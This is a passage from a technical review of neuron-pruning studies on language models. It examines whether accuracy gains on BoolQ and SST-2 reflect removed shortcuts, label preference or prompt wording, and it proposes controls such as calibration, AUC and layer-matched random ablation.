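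Zhou and colleagues set the three thresholds by grid search. For each combination, they mask the selected neurons and measure the average logit of each label on 20 examples per class. They keep the combination that brings these averages closest to equal. Unlike Ali and colleagues' search, this one doesn't use accuracy. On SST-2, 80 combinations produced only four different sets of neurons. The examples' labels serve only to balance the classes, and about 40 unlabelled examples per class worked as well.

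Masking resets the selected neurons' activations without changing the weights. The same criteria apply to each attention head's output at the last token before the answer.

These are the results for some of the 12 datasets, with one solved example per class in the prompt. The task in TREC is to classify questions by type, and MNLI is an inference task.

| Llama 2 7B | Unchanged | Neurons masked | Heads masked | Both |
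|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 87.22 | 94.17 | 94.22 | 94.54 |
| SST-5 | 46.97 | 47.09 | 52.68 | 53.79 |
| TREC | 72.92 | 73.04 | 80.68 | 80.80 |
| MNLI | 53.83 | 54.59 | 52.83 | 54.97 |
| COPA | 67.60 | 69.20 | 68.50 | 69.00 |
| MMLU | 41.73 | 42.62 | 44.67 | 44.83 |
| Average of all 12 | 67.07 | 68.39 | 69.69 | 70.46 |

Masking neurons alone raised SST-2 accuracy by 7 points, more than pruning by integrated gradients did for any of Ali and colleagues' models. Zhou and colleagues chose these neurons because they hardly respond to the input, so they can't have been detecting a cue in the sentence. On the other 11 datasets, masking neurons gained only 0.8 points on average, so SST-2 seems unusually easy to improve this way.

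Some of the label preference comes from copying the solved examples in the prompt. Ali and colleagues' prompts contain no solved examples, so their models should have less label preference to remove. Across five draws of examples, the standard deviation on SST-2 fell from 6.03 points to 0.62 with both kinds of masking. The larger Llama 2 13B had less room to improve on SST-2, where its accuracy rose from 93.90% to 95.46%.

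Zhou and colleagues also masked a fixed set of eight attention heads that their method had often flagged. Average accuracy on six tasks rose from 70.84% to 73.98%, compared with 74.84% when they chose the components separately for each task. Better accuracy on several tasks is therefore not enough to show that a single edit removed a shortcut, since it could have removed a preference the tasks share.

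### Neurons that favour a digit

Models also prefer particular tokens in tasks other than classification. In many collections of numbers, 1 is the leading digit about 30% of the time and 9 less than 5%, a pattern known as Benford's law. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, found a similar skew in a large training corpus. They then built seven sets of arithmetic problems whose answers contain every digit equally often. The models they tested produced too many small digits, especially 1. The skew was even stronger at the first wrong digit of a wrong answer.

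To find the neurons responsible, they also apply the logit lens, but they use ranks instead of logits. A neuron's selectivity for digit i is

selectivity(i) = S / rank(i)

where rank(i) is the position of digit i when all tokens in the vocabulary are ordered by the neuron's scores, and S is the sum of the ranks of all ten digits. Averaged over a model's neurons, selectivity followed the frequency of digits in the corpus closely, with a correlation of 0.949.

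They then pruned the 0.01% of neurons most selective for the digit 1, which is about 35 neurons in Llama 2 7B, and only at steps where the model was writing a digit. That digit became rarer in all 16 combinations of model and task. For Mistral 7B on finding roots to the nearest integer, its share fell from 21.6% to 10.7%. But accuracy rose in 11 combinations, fell in four and stayed the same in one, with changes between −1.4 and +1.3 points.

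Shao and colleagues treat the corrected answers as evidence that digit preference causes errors, because they consider coincidence unlikely. But almost any disturbance to a model corrects some answers and spoils others, and the small net gain weakens their argument. On linear equations, pruning corrected 5.05% of Qwen2.5's answers but raised accuracy by only 0.68 points, so about 4.4% must have changed from right to wrong.

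Removing the neurons clearly changes how often the model writes 1. The effect on accuracy is small because making 1 less likely doesn't help the model choose the correct digit from the other nine. With only two labels, however, every wrong answer that flips becomes right. Label preference is therefore more likely to explain the gains on BoolQ and SST-2 than gains on tasks with many possible answers.

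### Correcting the output instead

If the problem is a preference for one label, there is no need to touch the network. Output calibration estimates the preference and subtracts it from the label scores. The methods differ mainly in how they estimate it:

- Contextual calibration runs the prompt with an empty item such as "N/A" in place of the real one.
- Domain-context calibration uses random words from the task's own texts.
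- Batch calibration averages the label scores over a batch of real, unlabelled items.

With two labels, each method predicts "positive" if the margin exceeds a reference value c, and the methods differ only in their choice of c (*Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, 2026). None of them can improve the ranking of the inputs, so any gain measures how badly placed the original threshold was.

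In Zhou and colleagues' comparison on SST-2, contextual calibration raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 87.22% to 92.24%, and domain-context calibration raised it to 94.15%. The latter is only 0.4 points below UniBias, a difference within the variation between draws of examples. Subtracting a single number at the output therefore achieves nearly all of UniBias's gain on SST-2.

Calibration can also lower accuracy. In *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning* (2025), a Qwen model with eight solved examples in the prompt had an SST-2 accuracy of 76.09% without calibration. Contextual calibration raised this to 89.53% and batch calibration to 86.52%, but domain-context calibration lowered it to 71.72%. On a hate-speech task, contextual calibration lowered accuracy from 61.33% to 38.67%. These two figures add up to exactly 100% and neither varied between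 draws, so the model had apparently switched from always giving one label to always giving the other.

The best evidence on a model that Ali and colleagues also pruned comes from Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*. They take 100 questions with equal numbers for each answer, compute the average log-probability of each answer, and subtract these averages on all other questions. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with two solved examples in the prompt, the results were as follows:

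| | Unchanged | Change after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Sums, yes/no | 78.8 | +5.8 |
| bAbI, short reading passages, yes/no | 86.6 | +2.1 |
| COMPS, properties of things, yes/no | 86.3 | 0.0 |
| EWoK, everyday situations, yes/no | 75.0 | +0.5 |
| SNLI, inference | 53.4 | +3.7 |
| MNLI, inference | 59.7 | +4.7 |
| MMLU, four subject groups | 56.5 to 72.6 | −0.4 to +0.3 |

On inference, correcting the output gained more than the 1.7 points that pruning gained on the same model, so label preference could account for all of pruning's gain. On MMLU, correcting the output gained nothing, while pruning gained 3.2 points. This is some of the best evidence that pruning does more than correct label preference, but it isn't conclusive, because the two solved examples may already have reduced that preference.

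Bhatt and Ivanova did not test BoolQ. Their yes/no results range from no gain to a gain of almost 6 points, which shows that label preference can matter for this model but not how much it matters on BoolQ. The size of the effect depends heavily on the prompt, and Ali and colleagues' BoolQ prompt is unusual.

### What the BoolQ prompt asks

The prompt begins "Is the answer to the question encapsulated in the passage?", tells the model to confirm with "yes" or "no", and then gives the passage and the question. Read literally, this asks whether the passage contains the answer, not what the answer is. Because Clark and colleagues paired each question with a passage that answers it, the literal reply is "yes" nearly every time. For the question about the San Jose Sharks, the literal reply is "yes" but the correct answer is "no". A model that always took the prompt literally would score about 62%.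 *Do Answers to Boolean Questions Need Explanations?* (2021) adds annotations of the supporting evidence to BoolQ, and these could show how often a passage lacks it.

All four models score well above 62%, so they evidently guess the prompt's intended meaning most of the time. But a model that guessed wrong on some questions would make exactly the errors that pruning could fix. Suppose Llama 3.1 gets 85% right when it answers the BoolQ question itself, which is roughly what one pruned version scored with this prompt. Its actual score of 75.19% would then mean that it took the prompt literally on 43% of the questions, and its score of 82.35% after pruning would mean that it did so on 12%.

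On this explanation, the high-scoring neurons helped the model follow the instruction as written, and removing them raised accuracy because the instruction was wrong. This would also explain why the gains differ so much. Mistral starts at 86.14% accuracy, so it cannot often be following the prompt literally, and it gains only 1.5 points.

Most researchers ask the model the question directly. *Is ChatGPT a General-Purpose Natural Language Processing Task Solver?* (2023), for example, uses a prompt that instructs the model to answer a question based on the context, with exactly "yes" or "no". Ali and colleagues don't report how their four models do with such a prompt, before or after pruning, so their results don't show whether pruning works better than asking directly.

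The BoolQ scores that Ali and colleagues report for Llama 2 (70.52%) and Llama 3.1 (75.19%) look low compared with an older model's score. In *Dynamic Low-Rank Sparse Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2025), the original 7-billion-parameter Llama scores 75.05% without solved examples or instruction tuning. Llama 2 should do better than that, and so should Llama 3.1, which is two generations newer. Differences in how researchers extract the answer could explain part of the gap, but the prompt seems the most likely cause.

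Even wording unrelated to the task can change a model's accuracy. In *More Than Just Style* (2026), instructions to adopt a personality lowered a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on BoolQ by about 4 points, more than the 2.4 points that Qwen2.5 gained from pruning. The accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model changed by less than a point.

Two of the other prompts also have faults, at least as printed. The Balanced COPA prompt asks for "the most reasonable question", although the options are statements, and it doesn't specify whether the model should look for a cause or an effect. The inference prompt offers the answers "true", "false" and "unclusive", the last of which isn't a word. Pruning might help a model handle these instructions without making it better at the underlying task.

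### SST-2 under other prompts

The SST-2 prompt does not have this problem. It asks the model to consider the sentiment of the sentence and respond briefly with "positive" or "negative". If something other than a shortcut explains the gains on SST-2, it is more likely to be label preference.

Calibration can reach scores as high as those of the pruned models. Pruned Llama 2 scores 93.54%, and the calibrated Llama 2 models in Zhou and colleagues' comparison score between 92.24% and 94.15% on the same number of test sentences. Pruned Llama 3.1 scores 92.14%, compared with 94.61% for a Llama model with domain-context calibration in *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning*. For Qwen, pruning is slightly ahead, at 90.36% against 89.53% for the best of the three calibrations. These comparisons aren't conclusive, because the calibrated models had solved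 examples in their prompts and some are different versions from the pruned models. But scores this high are possible without changing the order in which a model ranks the sentences.

In their steering experiments, Wang and colleagues shifted the selected attention heads by a fixed vector instead of strengthening them. Llama 2 scored 91.43%, almost the same as with random heads strengthened and within one percentage point of their full method. We would also expect this result if the intact model's threshold was badly placed and almost any push in the right direction corrected it.

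Label preference could also explain why accuracy fell when Ali and colleagues used misclassified SST-2 sentences. If most of the model's mistakes went in one direction, nearly all ten sentences would have the same correct label. A search guided by them would select whatever pruning produced that label most often, even if it overcorrected.

### Telling the explanations apart

The easiest control is a confusion matrix like the one above for each model before and after pruning, with an extra column for replies that are neither label, since a model's score may rise simply because it gives more answers in the expected form. Comparing the answers item by item also shows the direction of each change. If pruning turns 300 "yes" answers into "no" and 60 "no" answers into "yes", a constant shift toward "no" can't be the whole explanation, because it would not turn any "no" into "yes".

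Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, prevents a model from gaining by giving the more common answer more often, but it can still rise when only the threshold moves. In the worked example, it rises from 68.4% to 79.9% for this reason, a larger increase than in plain accuracy.

The AUC (area under the curve) avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" question has a larger margin than a randomly chosen "no" question, so adding a constant to every margin doesn't change it. If pruning raises the AUC by more than chance would explain, the pruned model is better at ranking "yes" questions above "no" questions.

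The unpruned model should also get the same help as the pruned one. For BoolQ, this means:

1. Take the ten labelled examples that guided the pruning and compute the intact model's margin on each.
2. Average the margins of the "yes" questions and of the "no" questions separately, and place the threshold halfway between the two averages.
3. Measure accuracy on the test set with this threshold.
4. Do the same for the pruned model and compare the two.

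Ten examples are enough to make this method competitive. If the margins in each class follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, the estimated threshold will typically be off by about a third of that standard deviation. For a model that could reach 85% accuracy on balanced classes, an error of that size lowers accuracy by about one percentage point. *TriCalRAG* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosing faults in computer systems, already uses contextual and batch calibration as a diagnostic to find out whether label preference explains a model's lopsided predictions.

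The prompt's wording needs a separate control, because misreading the prompt can also lower the AUC. If the model sometimes judges whether the passage contains the answer, rather than what the answer is, its margins in those cases carry little information about the answer. Pruning that corrected this misreading would raise the AUC without removing any shortcut. The control is to run both models with several prompts, including one that asks the question directly, and to test neurons chosen with one prompt on all the others.

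Gains from correcting a model's label preference should mostly disappear when the prompt is reworded. Bhatt and Ivanova applied corrections estimated with one prompt to another prompt for the same model and dataset. Only 10% of the corrections kept at least four fifths of their benefit, and the average effect on accuracy was close to zero. If a pruned model kept its gain across wordings, it would be hard to attribute that gain to a corrected label preference.

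Changing the label words tests whether the neurons promote a particular word or a particular answer. The prompt can ask for "A" if the answer is "yes" and "B" if it is "no", and then swap the two letters. Removing a neuron that only promotes the word "yes" should have much less effect with either assignment of letters. Removing one that promotes "A" should raise accuracy with one assignment and lower it with the other, while removing one that links a misleading cue to the wrong answer should raise accuracy with both.

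| Control | Label preference | Misread prompt | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of changed answers | Almost all one way | Mostly "yes" to "no" | Both ways, if the cue can favour either answer |
| AUC after pruning | Unchanged | Can rise | Rises |
| Unpruned model, calibrated | Matches pruned model | May fall short | Falls short |
| Unpruned model, direct question | Depends on the new prompt | Matches pruned model | Falls short |
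| Neurons chosen with another prompt | Little gain | Little gain with a direct question | Gain remains |
| Letters as labels, in both orders | Gain shrinks or reverses | Gain can remain | Gain remains |

More than one of these explanations can be true, so the size of each effect matters more than whether it passes or fails a test. For example, a direct question might raise the intact Llama 3.1 from 75.2% to 80% on BoolQ, and calibration might raise it further to 81%. If the pruned model still reached 82.4% under the same conditions, only the remaining 1.4 points would need a shortcut to explain them.

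## Whether the removed neurons are the cause

The claim that the removed neurons caused the model's errors can mean several things, and pruning experiments usually support only the weakest of them. This would be true even if Llama 3.1's gain on BoolQ survived every control discussed so far, so that random pruning with the same search couldn't match it and neither calibration nor a plainer prompt explained it.

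### Four claims about cause

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Removing these neurons is enough to raise accuracy | Accuracy before and after, on new questions |
| Specificity | Removing other, comparable neurons doesn't raise it | Random sets of the same size from the same layers |
| Necessity | The gain is impossible while these neurons stay in place | Failed attempts to get the gain in other ways |
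| Encoding | The neurons respond to the shortcut and pass its influence on to the answer | Questions in which the cue changes but the correct answer doesn't |

No claim in the table follows from the ones above it. For example, unplugging a radio stops a song and unplugging a kettle doesn't, so the effect is specific to the radio's plug. But turning down the volume would also stop the song, so unplugging the radio isn't necessary, and the song isn't stored in the plug.

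Neurons are also "necessary" for an error in a weaker sense if removing them, with everything else unchanged, stops the network from making it. This follows directly from the ablation. Calling these neurons *the* mechanism behind the errors depends on the stronger claim in the table.

Ali and colleagues' results establish sufficiency on the datasets they used. Their random-pruning baseline is partial evidence of specificity. They do not test for encoding or for necessity in the strong sense.

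### Seven rankings compared

Specificity depends on whether a score picks out influential neurons. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) compares seven scores by removing the weight-matrix rows that each ranks lowest and highest. These rows come from all the matrices in the attention and feed-forward blocks, and Llama 3.1 8B has 1,376,256 of them. Zeroing a row of the gate or up matrix silences one whole neuron. Zeroing a row of the down matrix instead removes one of the 4,096 entries in the block's output, which slightly affects every neuron in the layer.

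The seven rankings are:

- random order
- magnitude, the average size of a row's weights
- Wanda, which multiplies the weights by the typical size of their inputs
- mean activation, the average size of a row's output
- integrated gradients, with 16 steps
- layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the model's output and divides the credit for it backwards, layer by layer
- a consensus ranking, which averages the ranks from integrated gradients and LRP

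For each ranking, they zero the lowest-ranked 30% of rows in one copy of the model and the highest-ranked 30% in another (they also try other shares). They then measure each copy's perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens between which a model is undecided at each step, so lower is better. Their main measure is the gap:

gap = perplexity without the highest-ranked rows − perplexity without the lowest-ranked rows

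A good ranking should give a large positive gap, because removing the top rows does much more harm than removing the bottom ones.

They also measure stability, as the correlation between the ranking computed from 8 text samples and the one computed from 128. A value of 1 means that the order is identical. These are the results for five of the rankings on Llama 3.1 8B, with the ratio of the two perplexities added:

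| Ranking | Stability | Perplexity, lowest 30% removed | Perplexity, highest 30% removed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 976,078 | 2.7 |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 139,874 | 930,749 | 6.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 97.8 | 1,400,000 | 14,000 |
| Consensus | 0.945 | 66.1 | 1,540,000 | 23,000 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830.4 | 8,320,000 | 10,000 |

The two most stable rankings are by far the worst at finding rows that the model can do without. Mean activation gives nearly the same order from 8 samples as from 128, yet removing the rows it ranks lowest destroys the model's performance. With Wanda, using more data raised the perplexity from about 197,000 to 360,000. Ali and colleagues got nearly identical BoolQ scores from different draws of 100 examples, but this doesn't show that their procedure selected the right neurons, since it could select the wrong ones every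 time.

The gap is a crude measure, because the perplexity of a badly damaged model is so large and erratic that it dominates the other term. Mean activation has a gap of 790,875, more than half that of integrated gradients, even though removing neurons from either end of its ranking badly damages the model. Even the random ranking has a gap of −116,854. The ratio separates good rankings from bad ones much more clearly.

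Integrated gradients perform relatively well, which supports Ali and colleagues' choice of method. Still, removing the lowest-ranked 30% of rows lowered average accuracy on eight tasks from 67.1% to 38.3%, not far above the roughly 30% that severely damaged models score. BoolQ accuracy fell from 82.4% to 59.4%. Several of the severely damaged models scored exactly 37.0% on BoolQ and one scored 63.0%, which suggests they answered "no" or "yes" to every question. General damage can therefore show up as a change in label preference.

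The 82.4% figure comes from the unpruned base version of Llama 3.1 8B, tested with a standard evaluation package on what appears to be a sample of 500 questions. Ali and colleagues' chat version reached that level only after pruning, which is another reason to suspect their prompt.

A ranking can also succeed just by picking the right layers. Eswar and colleagues test this with a layer-matched control, which removes the same number of rows from each layer as the ranking does, but picks them at random. For integrated gradients, the control's perplexity was 1,301, compared with 97.8 for the actual ranking, so the choice of rows within layers matters a lot. For LRP, the control's perplexity was 459, compared with 830.4 for the actual ranking. Removing random rows from the same layers did less harm than removing the ones LRP selected, so on this model LRP's advantage over a fully random ranking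 seems to come entirely from its choice of layers.

### The same refusals from different rows

Predicting text involves so much of a network that finding relevant rows is fairly easy. A harder test is to find the rows behind one behaviour. Eswar and colleagues try to make chat models refuse more harmful requests by removing rows that promote compliance. This resembles pruning for accuracy, where removing some neurons is supposed to let a better answer through. The procedure is contrastive, meaning that it compares two kinds of prompt:

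1. Take 64 pairs, each consisting of a harmful request and a matched harmless one.
2. At the end of each prompt, subtract the average logit of tokens that open a compliant reply (such as "Sure") from the average logit of tokens that open a refusal (such as "Unfortunately").
3. Attribute this margin to individual rows, and keep only the contributions that push towards compliance.
4. Rank the rows within each layer, and subtract each row's rank on harmless requests from its rank on harmful ones. Rows that encourage compliance with any request then drop out.
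5. Subtract a penalty for rows that matter for ordinary text, and zero the top-scoring rows.

They try 36 combinations of penalty and number of rows. They keep those where the model refuses at most 10% of harmless requests and has a perplexity of at most 100, then pick the one where it refuses the most harmful requests. On Llama 3.1 8B, most of the rows that LRP ranks highest are gate or up rows, so removing them silences whole neurons.

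The unedited model refuses 48.8% of hateful requests. Removing rows chosen by LRP, integrated gradients or their consensus raised the refusal rates for hate and crime to between 82% and 95%. Mean activation is a stable selection method, but removing the rows it chose lowered the refusal rate for hateful requests to 12.4%. The next table compares LRP with a layer-matched control averaged over three random sets.

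| Type of request | Refusals, LRP's rows removed | Refusals, random rows removed from the same layers |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 81.4% | 27.4% |
| Crime | 92.6% | 26.4% |
| Adult | 49.8% | 4.3% |
| Medical | 76.8% | 0.3% |
| Legal | 56.0% | 0.5% |

The comparison somewhat favours LRP, because the settings were tuned for LRP and reused for the random sets. But neighbouring settings changed the refusal rate by only about 10 to 20 points, and LRP leads the random sets by 46 to 77 points. This gap is strong evidence that the effect is specific to the selected rows.

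The chosen rows are not specific to refusal, even though removing other rows doesn't produce the same effect. The edits for hate and crime lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, by 22 to 34 points. Refusals of harmless requests that look harmful rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%. For medical and legal requests, the method had to remove up to 10% of all rows to get its effect, and GSM8K accuracy fell to about zero.

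The most important result for necessity is that LRP and integrated gradients select mostly different rows, yet both sets produce refusals. Only 3% to 6% of all the rows that either method selects are selected by both, so each method shares about 6% to 11% of its rows with the other. Eswar and colleagues conclude that refusal has many redundant carriers, and explicitly do not claim that any set is necessary. The overlap is still about ten times what chance would give, so a small shared core might produce much of the refusal behavior. Removing only the shared rows would test this.

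If BoolQ errors are similarly redundant, the neurons that Ali and colleagues removed are one of many sets whose removal would have worked. The pruned model would be just as useful, but calling the removed neurons the domain-specific mechanism would be misleading.

### What zeroing does to the rest of the network

Some neurons are never close to zero on real text. If a neuron's activation always lies between 3 and 5, setting it to zero gives the later layers an input unlike any they received in training. Their behaviour may change because the input is unusual rather than because they have lost information.

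Eswar and colleagues argue that this problem doesn't explain their results, partly because they zero the same number of rows for both terms of the gap, so any general disruption cancels out. But it cancels only if it is equally large in both cases, and zeroing the most influential rows surely disrupts the network more. Their comparisons with random rows are a better answer. Ali and colleagues also have a good answer, since an unfamiliar state should seldom make a model more accurate. The main exception is when it changes which label the model tends to prefer.

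Ablation can also replace a neuron's activation with a value other than zero. Mean ablation uses the neuron's average activation over many inputs, and resampled ablation uses its activation on another input chosen at random. Suppose a neuron adds its activation to the margin for "yes", and its activation is 5 when a misleading cue is present and 3 when it is absent. If half the questions contain the cue, the average is 4, so mean ablation sets the activation to 4 on every question.

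| Replacement | Change in margin, cue present | Change in margin, cue absent |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −5 | −3 |
| Mean | −1 | +1 |
| Resampled | 0 or −2 | 0 or +2 |

Zeroing, mean ablation and resampling all remove the cue's influence on average, but zeroing also lowers the margin by an average of 4 across all questions, which makes "no" more likely. Mean ablation keeps the neuron's average contribution to the margin and removes only the part that varies with the cue. Resampling has the same average effect as mean ablation and uses only values the neuron actually takes, but it adds some noise, so it needs several draws.

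Replacing many neurons' activations at once is harder. If one neuron is active only on praise and another only on blame, setting both to their means gives a combination that no sentence produces. Resampling both activations from the same other sentence avoids this, but they may still be inconsistent with the remaining neurons, which respond to the current sentence.

The difference between zero and mean ablation gives a useful test of pruning. Let aⱼ(x) be the activation of neuron j on input x (the product of its gate and up factors), āⱼ its average, and dⱼ its fixed output vector. Pruning a set of neurons subtracts their total contribution from the layer's output, and that contribution has two parts:

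Σⱼ aⱼ(x)dⱼ = Σⱼ āⱼdⱼ + Σⱼ (aⱼ(x) − āⱼ)dⱼ

The first sum on the right is the same vector for every input, while the second varies with the input and averages to zero. One test is to leave all the neurons in place and subtract only the constant vector. If this produces the full gain on BoolQ, the gain doesn't depend on removing any response to a cue. Another test is to prune the neurons and add the constant vector back, which is mean ablation. If the gain remains, a constant push towards one answer can't explain it.

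A large constant effect is quite plausible, since Gröger and colleagues saw gains from constant vectors and Zhou and colleagues saw gains from masking nearly constant neurons. Ali and colleagues only set weights to zero, so their results combine the constant effect with the effect that varies with the input.

Another difficulty is that an ablation can have little effect even when the neuron was contributing to the answer, because the rest of the model can compensate. A second neuron may already do the same job, as in the earlier example of two neurons whose combined effect has a cap. Llama models also rescale the hidden state to a standard size before each block, so removing one large contribution makes all the others relatively larger.

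In *Fairness Pruning*, Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026) report an apparent case of compensation. To find neurons involved in social bias, they use pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "Christian" and "Muslim", and score each neuron by how much its average activation differs between the two. In Llama 3.2 1B, one neuron scored 32% higher for religion than any other. Zeroing it changed the overall bias scores on BBQ by only 0.12 and −0.07 points, and the model's continuations of five of nine prompts were identical. They conclude that the rest of the circuit compensates for the missing neuron.

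This neuron is in the model's last layer, followed only by a rescaling and the conversion to logits, so no other neuron could have adjusted to its absence. At most, other neurons were already pushing the output in the same direction. The neuron may also have little influence on the answer, because the score measures how strongly a neuron reacts to a word, not how that reaction affects the answer.

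### Side effects of removing social-bias neurons

Most neurons take part in several functions, so removing them for one purpose can impair the others. Research on social bias provides useful evidence about this because researchers know the cue (a name or a group) and can vary it.

Liu and colleagues' IG² method attributes the gap between two groups to neurons. In *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026) adapted it to three chat models, silenced the neurons it found, and tested the models in English, Chinese, German and Filipino. The last column gives accuracy on exam-style questions unrelated to bias.

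| Model | Bias score | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 → 0.07 | 53.5% → 43.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.60 → 0.47 | 57.1% → 52.7% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.39 → 0.29 | 41.0% → 39.5% |

General accuracy fell by 1.5 to 10.3 points, and Llama, whose bias score fell the most, also lost the most accuracy. The bias score is the share of stereotyped answers minus the share of anti-stereotyped ones on BBQ questions that don't give enough information for an answer. A model that guessed at random would score zero, so some of Llama's improvement may come from damage to the model. Removing neurons chosen instead by how selectively they fire on biased sentences lowered the bias scores by only 1% to 20%, so the choice of neurons matters.

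Accuracy gains are better evidence than falls in bias that the removed neurons are the cause, because damaging a model can easily lower its measured bias but is unlikely to raise its accuracy. Still, the large loss on Llama 3.1 is a warning for anyone who prunes that model, as Ali and colleagues do.

Martra and colleagues removed far fewer neurons than Ali and colleagues and found almost no side effects. Llama 3.2 1B kept an average of 99.49% of its scores on five general tests. They present this as the result of removing up to 40 neurons, but they ran these tests on models with 5 or 20 removed. Because they removed so few, the result is weak evidence about Ali and colleagues' method.

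The effect on bias was erratic. For religion, the bias score on ambiguous questions went from 5.33% in the intact model to 5.00% with one neuron removed, 3.67% with five and 6.67% with 40. Martra and colleagues infer that these neurons regulate bias, with some amplifying stereotypes and others restraining them. Their score for neurons measures the size of each neuron's reaction but not its direction, so it does not separate the two kinds. This explanation is plausible, but the percentages are consistent with a test of 600 questions, in which case five answers switching from one group to the other would account for the fall from 5.33% to 3.67%.

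A result from Llama 3.2 3B is more convincing. Removing 20 neurons lowered the model's score on ambiguous questions from 6.00% to 1.50%. On questions that gave enough information, the score fell from 3.84% to −1.67%, so its answers now leaned against the stereotype. However, neither model's reported results include a comparison with removing random neurons, so it remains unclear whether the effects are specific to the neurons chosen.

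How well an edit transfers to other contexts is the subject of *Breaking Down Bias*, in which Ma, Salinas and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3 8B what price to offer a seller. The only difference between the prompts was whether the seller's name was typical of Black or white Americans. The model suggested lower prices for Black-associated names, with an average difference of −0.59 standard deviations. The remaining difference depended on which prompts they had used to find the neurons:

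| Prompts used to find the neurons | Remaining difference |
|---|---|
| None (intact model) | −0.59 |
| The same product | +0.07 |
| Nine other products | −0.20 |
| Services, activities and finance | −0.37 |

At least 98% of the replies were still plausible prices. Ma and colleagues conclude that no universal "bias neuron" exists and that much of the bias is specific to its context. But the number of neurons removed also differs between the rows. To find neurons that generalize, Ma and colleagues kept only those that appeared in all nine relevant sets, and the version based on other kinds of request changed the model least. The weaker effect may therefore partly reflect the removal of fewer neurons, which a comparison with equal numbers would reveal.

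The same could happen with a dataset shortcut. A tendency to answer "yes" when words overlap may involve partly different neurons for sports questions and legal ones, and ten examples would reveal only some of them. Overlap is also useful for finding the relevant sentence in a passage, so the neurons that detect it probably help with reading in general. Removing them would very likely hurt performance on other reading tasks.

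Bias can also fall while the neurons that drive it stay in place. In *Knowing Bias, Doing Better*, Pan, Raj and colleagues (2026) present KnowBias, a method that strengthens neurons that help a model recognise bias. They find these neurons with Dai and colleagues' attribution method and as few as 45 yes/no questions, such as whether it is racial bias to believe one race is better at solving problems. They then multiply the neurons' activations by a constant whenever the model runs.

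KnowBias had the best average rank of eight methods at reducing bias across three models, and it clearly beat strengthening the same number of random neurons. On one test, neurons found with questions about race reduced gender bias slightly more than neurons found with questions about gender. This suggests that recognising bias is less tied to context than showing it.

KnowBias usually had smaller side effects than CRISPR, Yang and colleagues' method of pruning bias neurons. On Llama 3.1 8B, pruning for racial bias lowered accuracy on a set of science questions from 57.8% to 46.6%, while KnowBias lowered it to 54.9%. But KnowBias lowered this model's scores on all four general tests by 2.4 to 3.5 points, while pruning for gender bias raised three of the four.

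KnowBias gets the effect without removing the supposed bias neurons, which is evidence that removing them isn't necessary. Strengthening the neurons that support a better reading of the passage might likewise stop a model from relying on a shortcut. Li and colleagues use a similar idea when they double the activations of "good" neurons.

### Controls for the BoolQ result

These experiments suggest four controls for Llama 3.1 on BoolQ. Take the version with 35% of one layer removed, which is 5,018 neurons.

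A layer-matched control is to remove 5,018 random neurons from the same layer, and to repeat this with 99 different sets. The random sets should come from the 9,318 neurons that the original method left in place, because a draw from the whole layer would include about 35% of the neurons that the method removed and might get part of the gain from them.

Restoring all 5,018 removed neurons recreates the original model, so restoring them in ten groups of about 500, one group at a time, is more informative. If one group brings back most of the errors, the others were largely irrelevant, and researchers have a much smaller set to examine. Researchers can also repeat the search with all 5,018 excluded. A similar gain from removing a completely different set would show that the original neurons weren't necessary.

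A graded test can keep the set of neurons fixed and multiply its output by 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. This is cleaner than pruning a larger share of the layer at each step, as Ali and colleagues do, because each step then adds new neurons that may have opposite effects. The multiplier should be applied to the columns of the down matrix, since scaling the gate rows would not change the output in proportion. It should also go above 1, because if the neurons cause particular errors, strengthening them should produce more errors of the same kind. A constant preference for one label can also give a smooth curve, so this test needs to be combined with the earlier tests of label preference.

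Testing the BoolQ-pruned model and the layer-matched random versions on unrelated tasks can show whether the removed neurons had other uses. The tests should cover SST-2, MMLU, ordinary text and long written answers. Long answers matter because one-word replies can hide serious damage. In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, a 7-billion-parameter maths model lost 15% of its neurons, and its GSM8K accuracy fell only from 94.5% to 89.2%. But the share of answers in which it got stuck repeating itself or failed to stop rose from 0.45% to 16.9%. That experiment pruned every layer, so a model pruned in one layer should suffer less. If the BoolQ-pruned model loses more on other reading tasks than the randomly pruned versions do, the removed neurons helped with those tasks too.

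## Tests in which the shortcut is known

To test whether removed neurons respond to a shortcut, researchers need a cue they can identify in every test item. They can then measure how much worse the model does when the cue points to the wrong answer, and whether removing the neurons changes that difference.

### The agreement-conflict gap

A known cue divides a test set in two. In the agreement set, the cue points to the correct label, and in the conflict set, it points to the wrong one. If the cue is high word overlap, which suggests "yes", the BoolQ question about the San Jose Sharks belongs in the conflict set. The gap measures how far the model relies on the cue:

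gap = accuracy on the agreement set − accuracy on the conflict set

A model that ignores the cue has a gap near zero, provided the two sets are equally hard in other respects. Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the two accuracies:

overall accuracy = s × agreement accuracy + (1 − s) × conflict accuracy

Here, s is the share of items in the agreement set. A cue that predicts the label has an s above one half, so overall accuracy depends mostly on items where the shortcut works.

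In an invented test of 1,000 items, the cue agrees with the label on 700 and conflicts with it on 300:

| | Agreement set | Conflict set | Overall | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 90% | 60% | 81% | 30 |
| Pruned model A | 94% | 64% | 85% | 30 |
| Pruned model B | 88% | 78% | 85% | 10 |

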